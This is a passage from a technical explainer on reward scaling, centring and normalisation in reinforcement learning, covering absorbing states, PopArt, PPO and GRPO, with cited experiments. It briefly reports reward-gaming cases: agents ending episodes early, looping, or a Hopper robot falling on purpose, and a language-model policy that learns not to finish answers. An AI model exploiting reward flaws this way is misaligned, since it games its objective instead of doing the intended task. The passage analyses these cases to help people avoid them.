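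Kostrikov and colleagues replace the implicit zero with a learned reward. Their code adds an absorbing state to the end of each finished trajectory, from the expert and the learner alike, and an extra input tells the discriminator which state it is. The return from the last step T is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(absorbing)/(1 − γ).

With an absorbing state, a constant in the discriminator's reward applies both before and after the episode ends, so it no longer favours ending or continuing. If the expert finishes the task and the learner keeps looping, the absorbing state looks typical of the expert and earns a high reward. In experiments, calculating the absorbing state's value directly was much less stable than learning it from stored transitions.

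One experiment tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing-state reward, the agent failed completely, whereas an agent trained with the full method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The pseudocode for the full method also uses a different reward function, log D − log(1 − D), so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the absorbing state.

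The method has a weakness when episodes can end in several ways, because success and failure lead to the same absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, that state's reward counts 99 times as much as the reward for a single step. The agent may therefore gain a lot by ending the episode in any way, and little more by ending it successfully.

### Neutral rewards

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* proposes using log D − log(1 − D), which it calls neutral because it can take either sign, without a learned absorbing-state reward. If the idealised discriminator gives −R for every non-expert action, the penalties for the backward steps in a loop outweigh the rewards for the later forward steps, so looping never increases the return. In the pit example, the 20 undecided steps now carry no penalty and the jump still carries a penalty of 4.6, so the agent gains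 nothing by jumping.

The researchers compared the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. In DistShift, the agent must reach the goal without touching lava. The table gives success rates in percent, from 20 test episodes for each of three training runs.

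| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

A constant penalty alone solved Empty, without any information from the expert. With the learned absorbing-state reward, the agent succeeded on GoToDoor 26% of the time, about as often as it would have by opening a door at random. However, the researchers tested their own version of that method, which, unlike the original, learned only from fresh data.

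The neutral reward did best overall, but its lead over log D is modest given only three training runs. The paper describes log D as failing on tasks with several endings, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 83% to 93%.

A formula that allows both signs can still produce mostly negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so D is low almost everywhere. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this formula often end episodes early to avoid the resulting negative rewards. If D is 0.1 on each of the 20 steps in the pit example, the rewards along the route total about −40, so jumping for a reward of −4.6 is attractive again.

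### How standardisation can introduce a bias

Dividing rewards by a standard deviation keeps their signs, but subtracting their mean can change the signs. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Centring makes every reward zero, so a policy that wanders forever is as good as one that goes straight to the goal.

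Centring can also make failure attractive. Suppose a walking robot earns 2 per step on level ground and 1 on rough ground, with an average of 1.8 in the training data. Falling ends the episode. The robot faces 10 rough steps followed by 20 level ones. With γ = 1, finishing the course is worth 50 in raw rewards. After centring, it is worth 10·(−0.8) + 20·0.2 = −4, so the robot does better by falling over immediately.

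If the original zero was correct, the code can preserve it by applying the same shift to the rewards after the episode ends. When the shift subtracts a mean of μ, this means adding a final reward of −μ/(1 − γ) when the agent enters the absorbing state, which is −180 for μ = 1.8 and γ = 0.99. A set of training notes listed on ecosyste.ms recommends scaling rewards but not shifting them, because shifting affects the agent's "will to live".

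Fixed-length episodes avoid the problem. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which standardised its learned rewards, removed variable-length episodes so that human feedback would be the agent's only guide to the task. Learning an absorbing-state reward doesn't achieve this, according to the documentation for the `imitation` library, because the episode's ending still reveals information about the task.

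Recent imitation work still adjusts the reward's sign to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) improves a pretrained robot policy with a reward based on how likely an imitation policy is to take each action. This reward is positive for expert-like actions in familiar states, which would encourage the robot to delay success. The method therefore bounds the reward and subtracts its maximum, so that finishing sooner gives a higher return. It reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated manipulation tasks, but this result does not isolate the effect of the shift. On a task that can also end in failure, the same shift could cause termination bias.

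### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as managing stock in a warehouse, have no natural end. A constant offset then can't change the best policy, but it can make the value function much harder to learn. Let r(π) be the average reward per step under policy π. Writing each reward as r(π) plus its deviation from r(π) gives

V(s) = r(π)·(1 + γ + γ² + …) + E[ Σ_t γ^t·(R_{t+1} − r(π)) ]

= r(π)/(1 − γ) + centred value of s.

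The first term is the same for every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose an action. With an average reward of 3, it equals 300 at γ = 0.99 and 3,000 at γ = 0.999.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, where the step from A to B earns 3 and the other two steps earn nothing. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and the centred values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. A network that predicts the uncentred values with errors of 1% or 2% could easily get the order of the states wrong.

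Reward centring subtracts an estimate R̄ of the average reward from every reward. The simple form keeps a running average,

R̄ ← R̄ + β·(R − R̄),

where β here is a step size, not the KL coefficient. Unlike the mean on a fixed reference set, R̄ changes as the policy changes.

The simple form measures the average reward of whichever policy collected the data. Many algorithms use that data to learn about a different policy, whose average reward may not be the same. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the policy being evaluated earned 0.25 per step, but the estimate R̄ settled at about 0.5 because the policy collecting the data earned more. An error of 0.25 in R̄ shifts every value by 0.25/(1 − γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99.

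The second form uses the temporal-difference (TD) error δ, the gap between a value estimate and the estimate one step later:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(s') − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ

R̄ ← R̄ + η·α·δ.

α and η are step sizes. When another policy collected the data, both updates also multiply δ by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. A positive δ means the step went better than V and R̄ predicted, so both estimates rise. This form does not always find the exact average, but it can remove most of the constant term.

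Naik and colleagues tested TD-based centring with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, on a task where the agent admits jobs to a group of servers. As γ increased from 0.99 to 0.999, typical learned values rose from 268 to 1,434 without centring, but only from 0.42 to 0.51 with it. Adding constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning performed but had little effect on the centred version.

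*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested TD-based centring on a larger scale, with 15 simulated robot tasks and ten runs of each. The table gives the average gain in reward during training, measured relative to a random policy. DDPG and TD3, like SAC, are algorithms that learn from stored data. The last column leaves out Swimmer, where the gains were unusually large.

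| Algorithm | Average gain | Average gain without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

Centring improved DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, by an average of 11% on six Atari games. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best result over all the settings they tried and tried more settings with centring than without.

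Adding 100 to every reward made the effect of centring clearer. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the uncentred algorithms lost 55% to 96% of their advantage over a random policy, while the centred ones performed about as well as before. Centring with a running average also helped in many tasks, even with algorithms that learn from stored data, but less than TD-based centring. Very high discount factors still reduced performance on some of the harder tasks, so γ still needs tuning when rewards are centred.

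### Fixed penalties beside a learned reward

The effect of a fixed penalty can depend on the offset of the other rewards. When a fall ends an episode, the agent receives the penalty and also loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step can increase the loss from falling by as much as 100.

Farrahi and Mahmood ran into this when they turned Hopper into a continuing task, using SAC with simple centring. After each fall, the simulator stood the robot up again. The bonus of 1 per step no longer deterred falls, because the robot lost only one bonus each time it fell. The agent learned to dive forward, fall, and dive again after each reset, which was faster than hopping. When they replaced the bonus with a penalty of 500 per fall, the agent did as well as one trained on ordinary episodes.

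The same issue arises with language models when a designer sets the score for some responses by hand. Suppose an unfinished answer receives −1 in place of the reward model's score. If the scores of finished answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, −1 is a moderate penalty. If finished answers score −5, −6 and −7, the unfinished answer gets the best score in the group, and the policy learns not to finish. GRPO's standardisation does not help because it keeps the order of the scores. Subtracting 1 from the reward model's score, instead of replacing it, makes the penalty independent of the offset, though its relative size still depends on the scale.

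If refusals get a fixed score, per-prompt offsets also affect how often the policy refuses. In the earlier example, the reference policy's answers averaged 6 on the trivia question and −2 on the poem. Suppose any refusal scores 0, the reference policy refuses 1% of the time, and β = 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that every answer to a prompt scores exactly the average for that prompt. On the poem, the best policy multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(2/0.5), or about 55, and refuses 36% of the time. On the trivia question, it almost never refuses. Setting the refusal score a fixed distance below the reference policy's average on the same prompt removes this difference.

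Offsets can also affect the length of a response. If a reward model scores every reasoning step and the code adds up the scores, a positive average score encourages extra steps and a negative one encourages stopping early. A KL penalty summed over tokens also lowers the reward more for long responses. At β = 0.05 and an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token, it subtracts 0.5 for a response of 100 tokens and 2.5 for one of 500.

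## Scaling rewards and advantages when a value function is trained

PPO trains a policy and a value network together, and the reward's scale affects both. Suppose a response scores 2, the value network predicted 1.5, and an engineer then multiplies every reward by 10. The table treats the whole response as one action and leaves out the KL penalty.

| | Original reward | Reward × 10, old predictions | Reward × 10, value network adjusted |
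|---|---|---|---|
| Return (the value network's target) | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Predicted value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5 |
| Squared value error | 0.25 | 342.25 | 25 |

The policy gradient is proportional to the advantage, so this response's contribution to it is 37 times as large at first and 10 times as large once the value network has adjusted. The value loss ends up 100 times as large. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the gradient of this loss grows by different amounts in different layers. In the last layer, the gradient is proportional to the error, so it grows tenfold. In the layers below, it is proportional to the error times the last layer's weights, and it grows a hundredfold because both are ten times larger.

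### What cancels the factor and what does not

Most PPO code standardises the advantages over each batch:

A' = (A − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

Once the value network has adjusted, the factor of 10 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Before then, its predictions differ too little between prompts, so every response to an easy prompt gets a high advantage, which adds noise.

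The batch has to be large enough to estimate the standard deviation reliably. With normally distributed advantages, the estimate is typically off by about 12% for a batch of 32 and 2% for a batch of 1,024. *REINFORCE++* (2025), a method without a value network, standardises over large batches like the latter. *Muesli* (2021) uses moving averages instead, so that small batches suffice. It also notes that normalised advantages stay large even when the policy is close to optimal, so it relies on a falling learning rate to make training settle.

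Adam, the usual optimiser, also cancels most of the factor, because it divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends dividing by the gradient's size under plain gradient descent but not under Adam. The cancellation fails when gradients are small compared with ε. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found in 12 Atari games that losses above about 1 all led to updates of similar size, but smaller losses led to smaller updates.

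Adam also adapts slowly to a sudden change in gradient size. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the average gradient adapts over about 10 steps and the average squared gradient over about 1,000. If a steady gradient becomes ten times larger, the updates are about five times their previous size after 17 steps and still three times that size after 100. Switching to a reward model with a larger scale midway through training could have this effect.

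| Part of the update | Do standardised advantages cancel the factor? | Does Adam? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy's update | Yes | Nearly |
| Size of a separate value network's update | No | Nearly |
| Balance of policy and value losses in a shared network | No | No |
| Weight of an entropy bonus in the loss | Yes | No |
| Fixed limit on changes in predicted value | No | No |
| Limit on the combined gradient | No | Partly |
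| KL penalty inside the reward, at fixed β | No | No |

Standardising the advantages worsens the balance between the policy and value gradients in a shared network. The policy gradient stays the same size, while the value gradient in the shared layers grows a hundredfold. If the two were equal at first, the policy's share of the total falls from half to about 1%. Adam rescales only the total, so the engineer has to divide the value-loss weight c₁ by 100 to restore the balance. With separate networks, c₁ matters much less.

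Gradient clipping can make the policy update depend on the size of the value gradient, even when the policy and value function are separate networks. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes standard code that scales the combined gradient of both networks down to a norm of 0.5 whenever it exceeds that limit. If the value gradient has a norm of 50, the code divides both gradients by about 100. Adam cancels the effect of dividing by a constant, but not of dividing by a number that varies from batch to batch.

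The same code limits changes in the predicted value by replacing the squared error with

max[ (V − G)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − G)² ],

where G is the target and ε is the width of PPO's ratio clip, often 0.2. A prediction that has already moved 0.2 towards its target gets no further gradient from that batch. Moving from 0 to 1.5 takes about 8 batches, and moving from 0 to 15 takes about 75.

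### Dividing by the spread of the running return

PPO code for robots and games often scales the rewards before computing anything else. Engstrom and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Keep a discounted sum of the rewards so far, R_t = γ·R_{t−1} + r_t.
2. Add each R_t to a running estimate of the standard deviation s.
3. Replace the reward r_t with r_t / s.

The code then usually clips the result to a range such as −10 to 10. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) still uses this procedure.

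R_t sums past rewards rather than the future rewards that make up the return, but the two usually have a similar spread, and R_t is available immediately. If rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1 and γ = 0.99, R_t has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1. Dividing the rewards by this number reduces their standard deviation to 0.14 and that of the returns to about 1.

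The procedure does not subtract a mean, so it doesn't introduce a new incentive to end or prolong an episode. But it keeps any unwanted offset, and clipping can then remove the differences between rewards. Suppose a reward model scores single responses between 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of 4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards between 10 and 15, and clipping at 10 makes them all equal. For single responses, it is therefore better to centre the scores first.

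### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed normalising the value network's targets and leaving the rewards alone. Their method, PopArt, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network computes a normalised prediction n(s) = w·h(s) + b, where h(s) is the output of its last hidden layer, and the value estimate is

V(s) = σ·n(s) + μ.

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation, and the network trains n(s) towards (G − μ)/σ. Updating μ and σ would normally change every value estimate at once. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same time:

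w_new = (σ/σ_new)·w

b_new = (σ·b + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1, b = 0 and w·h = 1.5, so the value is 1.5. New data then change μ to 15 and σ to 10. The adjusted layer gives w·h = 0.15 and b = −1.5, so n = w·h + b = −1.35. The value is still 10·(−1.35) + 15 = 1.5, and the network can now learn the larger returns from targets of ordinary size.

PopArt updates its normalisation statistics before it trains on a new target, which limits the effect of outliers. If each new target has weight η in the running averages, no normalised target can exceed √((1 − η)/η) in size. At η = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, however large the raw target is.

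The researchers tested PopArt with a version of DQN on 57 Atari games. The range containing 95% of the games' median gradient norms during training spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and less than two with PopArt. PopArt scored at least as well as reward clipping on 32 games, but much worse on some others. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to algorithms that also train a policy, using the same statistics to normalise the policy's updates.

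Normalisation statistics that adapt quickly can also make learning unstable. In the game Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at a million points, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's scale jumped after such events and that performance repeatedly collapsed. Their own method, which divides value errors by a scale estimated from all past data, remained stable.

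That method made no meaningful difference to an agent with one value function, probably because Adam already handled the scale. It helped greatly when one network learned ten value functions with different discount factors and reward clipping. This is consistent with the table above, because Adam can correct the size of a whole update but not the balance between losses that share a network.

### Can other settings replace reward normalisation?

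In principle, changing the rest of the PPO setup can reproduce the effect of normalising the reward. Let R be the reward model's score, added at the last token, with a KL penalty of β times the log-ratio at every token. Replace R with w·R + b and β with w·β. With γ = 1, every return G_t becomes w·G_t + b. If the value function changes in the same way, the advantages become

(w·G_t + b) − (w·V_t + b) = w·(G_t − V_t),

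and standardising them removes w. The value loss changes by a factor of w², which a new value-loss weight can absorb.

Standardising scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 gives w = 0.1 and b = −5. A run on standardised scores with β = 0.05 therefore has the same policy objective as a run on raw scores with β = 0.5 and one-hundredth of the value-loss weight. The result also holds for generalised advantage estimation, PPO's usual way of blending observed rewards with value predictions, because the blend is linear in both.

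The argument assumes that the value network has already learned the transformed values. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* trained its value network with a learning rate of 1.65·10⁻⁶. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a last layer with 4,096 inputs of size 1 could raise its output by about 0.007 per step. Raising the output from 0 to 50 would take around 7,400 steps if the other layers stayed fixed. The paper largely avoids this delay by starting the value network from the reward model, whose outputs already have roughly the right size.

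Schaul and colleagues saw this kind of delay in the game Skiing, which gives a large negative reward at every step. When predictions started near zero, the average value could take 500 million frames to become accurate. Initialising the output bias near the average return removed the delay, and the agent passed human performance within 2 billion frames. They ran only three seeds per setting and call the result preliminary.

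Every other constant with a fixed size, such as the value clip, must also change with w. If the normalisation uses running statistics, w changes during training, so no single β can reproduce the normalisation.

The equivalence fails more seriously when the code rescales the reward of every token. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes this step from normalising the final score with frozen statistics. One example is the optional step from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, described earlier, which rescales rewards around their batch mean. Suppose responses average 100 tokens, and the reward is 5 at the last token of each response and 0 at every other token. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. After rescaling, the reward is 10 at the last token and −0.05 at every other token.

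A response with 100 extra tokens now loses about 5, half of the reward for its score. The value network can learn the average penalty for the remaining tokens, but a response that runs longer than expected still gets a lower advantage. Per-token rescaling has therefore introduced an unintended length penalty.

Even where the equivalence is exact, normalisation is usually easier because the engineer changes one scale instead of retuning β, the value-loss weight and several clips. Settings from earlier runs are also more likely to work again.

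### What the ablations found

Engstrom and colleagues compared full PPO with a minimal version that lacked reward scaling, value clipping and the other techniques found mainly in code. The full version scored 17% to 20% higher on three simulated robot tasks. They then tried all 16 combinations of four techniques on two of the tasks. Reward scaling, a falling learning rate and the networks' initialisation each mattered for the best results.

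*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) tested many more settings on five such tasks. Normalising the value function's targets was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two, and clearly hurt performance on the fifth. The researchers suspect that this normalisation changes how fast the value network learns. Standardising advantages made little difference, and value clipping hurt performance at every width they tried.

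The most detailed comparison for language models is *Secrets of RLHF*, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. Reward scaling alone had little effect. Standardising and clipping either the rewards or the advantages made training more stable, though looser clips led to higher learned rewards and larger policy changes later in training. Some methods interfered with each other when combined. Training converged with two combinations: reward scaling with value clipping, and standardising and clipping both rewards and advantages without value clipping. The researchers advised against combining the methods further.

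These results are from 2023 and are best treated as historical. The researchers ran many of the comparisons on a subset of their data, stopped before the policies were fully trained, and judged them mainly by training curves. Some settings that looked stable still showed the same rises in KL divergence and response length that had preceded collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy gave lasting stability. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports that the TRL library's PPO still standardises advantages, and calls the step important.

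Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested a newer set of techniques on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. One was percentile scaling, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which uses the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns instead of a standard deviation. Sullivan and colleagues divided advantages by this gap only when it exceeded 1, to avoid amplifying small errors.

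With raw Atari scores, which differ enormously between games, the full set of techniques recovered most of the performance PPO achieves with clipped rewards. With clipped rewards, the techniques made little difference, and on the control tasks, whose rewards were already sensibly scaled, they made PPO worse. Percentile scaling alone helped slightly with raw scores and hurt slightly with clipped ones. Normalisation seems to help mainly when the original scale is bad, although none of these tasks used a learned reward.

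### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward can have a sensible overall scale and still barely distinguish the responses that the policy is likely to give. The gradient of the expected reward for one prompt is

E[ (r − r̄)·∇log π ],

where r̄ is the average reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the standard deviation of the reward times √E[‖∇log π‖²]. In the earlier example of a policy choosing equally between two responses, scores of 51 and 49 gave a gradient of 0.5. Scores of 50.01 and 49.99 rank the responses identically but give a gradient of 0.005.

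Razin and colleagues proved that when the reward variance is low, a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because the objective's higher derivatives are small too. By their bound, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time for a given improvement ten times longer. They also constructed cases in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

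To test this, they used RLOO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, with the ArmoRM reward model as the ground-truth reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the gaps between scores. The table shows four of the six, and ArmoRM itself, after normalisation to a common scale.

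| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy's true reward rose more slowly with the compressed reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

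For the first few passes, training on some of the learned reward models improved the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. In another experiment, with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

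Multiplying a low-variance reward by 10 at a fixed β weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so training may speed up, but the optimal policy moves further from the reference. Multiplying β by 10 as well leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under plain gradient ascent, scaling both acts like a learning rate ten times higher, and with standardised advantages it changes almost nothing.

Multiplying the rewards also doesn't make the useful differences easier to detect. Suppose rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, while the value network's errors vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 1% of the variance in the advantages then comes from real differences between responses. If the rewards are made ten times larger, the value network's errors are also ten times larger once it has adjusted, so the share is still about 1%. A reward model that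 separates the policy's responses better would raise this share. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training the reward model on the policy's own responses instead of other models' doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 7 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on the other models' responses by 13 points.

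## Deciding whether to divide by the reward spread within each prompt

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is only a baseline, but the division scales each prompt by its own factor, which changes how much that prompt counts in training. Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

### Three ways to scale the same rewards

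Let μ(x) and σ(x) be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group for prompt x. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with four responses each. The rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −3 in the wide group, and 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 in the narrow one. The table shows the advantage of the best response in each group.

| Method | Advantage | Wide group | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-wise division (GRPO) | (r − μ(x)) / σ(x) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
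| Centring only (Dr. GRPO, "GRPO done right") | r − μ(x) | 3 | 0.03 |
| Batch-wide division (as in REINFORCE++) | (r − μ(x)) / σ_batch | 1.90 | 0.019 |

Group-wise division removes the hundredfold difference between the two groups, while centring only and batch-wide division keep it. Those two methods differ by one scaling factor per batch, which Adam mostly cancels if the factor stays steady. The main decision is therefore whether prompts should count equally or in proportion to their reward spread.

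*ViRA* (2026) proves that group-wise division cancels any positive scale and any offset, even if they differ between groups, whereas a batch-wide divisor cancels only a scale that the whole batch shares. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, group-wise division keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

A batch-wide divisor should be computed from the centred rewards. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's mean and then standardises the results over the batch, because its groups vary in size. If the divisor were computed from raw rewards instead, adding 10 to every score in the narrow group would raise σ_batch from 1.58 to 5.24 and shrink every advantage by 70%. Comparisons do not determine that per-prompt offset, so it should not affect the size of the update.

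### Difficulty weights for right-or-wrong rewards

When a program marks answers as right (1) or wrong (0), the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy answers correctly. With centring only, the expected update for a prompt is proportional to ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. With division, it is proportional to

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. It is the same for p and 1 − p, so a prompt that the policy gets right 99% of the time also has a weight of about 10. Training with this weight maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) rather than average accuracy.

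A weight of 10 does not make very hard prompts dominate, because ∇p is small when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, if p is a logistic function of a single parameter, ∇p equals p(1 − p).

| p | Weight | Update, centring only | Update with division | Groups of 8 with no spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 92% |

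With centring only, the update for the hardest prompt is 4% as large as for the prompt at p = 0.5. Also dividing by the reward spread raises this to 20%.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for a finite group. With division, the update equals the group's reward standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of log π for correct and incorrect answers. With centring only, the standard deviation is squared. They applied these formulas to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that division raised very easy and very hard prompts' share of the update from 13.9% to 24.7%.

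Small groups limit how much division can change a prompt's weight. A group of 8 with at least one right and one wrong answer has between 1 and 7 correct answers, so dividing by its standard deviation multiplies the advantages by between 2.0 and 3.0. Averaged over random groups of 8, division raises the weight of a prompt at p = 0.01 relative to one at p = 0.5 by a factor of 1.4, compared with 5 under the formula for very large groups. With 64 responses, as in the DeepSeekMath run, the multiplier can reach 8.1.

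Small groups also give inaccurate estimates of a problem's difficulty. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. A group of 8 with both correct and incorrect answers has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so a correct answer's centred advantage is at most 0.875 instead of 0.95. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives an advantage of at most 2.65, whereas using the true solve rate would give 4.36. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that division does not remove this bias. The bias appears only when groups with identical rewards are left out, because the errors in the centred advantages average to zero over all groups.

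Dividing by the reward spread gives more weight to prompts with low spread, and whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. Thinking Machines omits the division from its training software partly because of this weighting. An engineer who cares most about average accuracy has the same reason to omit it, while one who wants progress on rarely solved problems may want the extra weight. In its guide, the company also attributes longer wrong answers to the division, but GRPO's separate step of dividing each response's loss by its length is a more direct source of length bias.

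### Division as a step size adapted to curvature

A gradient step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply, so a safe step is smaller there. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, use this to defend dividing by σ(x), the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times the reward variance. In a neighbourhood of the current parameters, it is also at most a constant times the standard deviation. Dividing by σ(x) therefore takes larger steps on prompts where the objective is flatter.

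The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- Each question has exactly one correct response.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that fixed features and adjustable weights determine its probabilities.
- The algorithm knows every gradient and every standard deviation exactly.
- The features of different prompts are orthogonal, so training on one prompt does not affect the others.
- The objective has no KL penalty.

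Under these assumptions, division multiplies the upper limit on how slowly training converges by C, where C is 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps. Division therefore has the better guarantee if this average is below 0.4. If every prompt had p = 0.5, C would be 1.25 and centring alone would have the better guarantee. The method with the better guarantee may still train more slowly in practice, because both guarantees are only upper limits.

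Ge and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math models on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with 8 responses per prompt. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and test | Group-wise division | Batch-wide division | Centring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, easier GSM8K | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5 billion, harder GSM8K | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
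| 1.5 billion, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7 billion, MATH training problems | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

Group-wise division improved the smaller model's score by 2 to 4 points over centring only, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.4 to 1.5 points. All methods used the learning rate that worked best for centring only, which should not favour division. The three methods performed alike early in training, but their results differed once some prompts had become much easier than others.

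For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were within the variation between seeds. The model could already solve 68% of the training problems, so few groups had mixed results, and those that did were similar in difficulty. On a harder training set, group-wise division ended about 6 points higher than centring alone on AMC, a competition benchmark, but that comparison used one seed.

The researchers also proposed a version, IS-GRPO, that picks prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and then divides by it. The two steps cancel in the expected update, which then points in the same direction as with centring only. The guarantee for this version does not need the orthogonality assumption, so it fits the experiments better, where the gradients of different prompts became less orthogonal during training. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% in the 7-billion-parameter test, perhaps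 because it rarely picked problems the model had already solved.

Other experiments with right-or-wrong rewards found small differences. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.3 points on one seed and 1.8 on the other, about the size of the variation between seeds. The two methods also differed in how the loss handled response length. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), dividing by the spread changed the average score by no more than 0.003 at every batch size, except on one version of the Pendulum control task, where GRPO did worse with it.

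The curvature argument partly carries over to learned rewards. Multiplying all the scores on a prompt by 0.01 also multiplies the curvature of its expected reward by 0.01, so a step 100 times larger is still safe if the gradient is exact. Judges who agree more about code than about poems produce larger score gaps on code, and dividing by the spread within each prompt can correct this flaw, which a single scale cannot do. But the argument assumes exact gradients, and a narrow spread of learned scores may consist mostly of the reward model's errors. A larger step then moves the policy further in the direction of those errors.

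### Small score differences become large advantages

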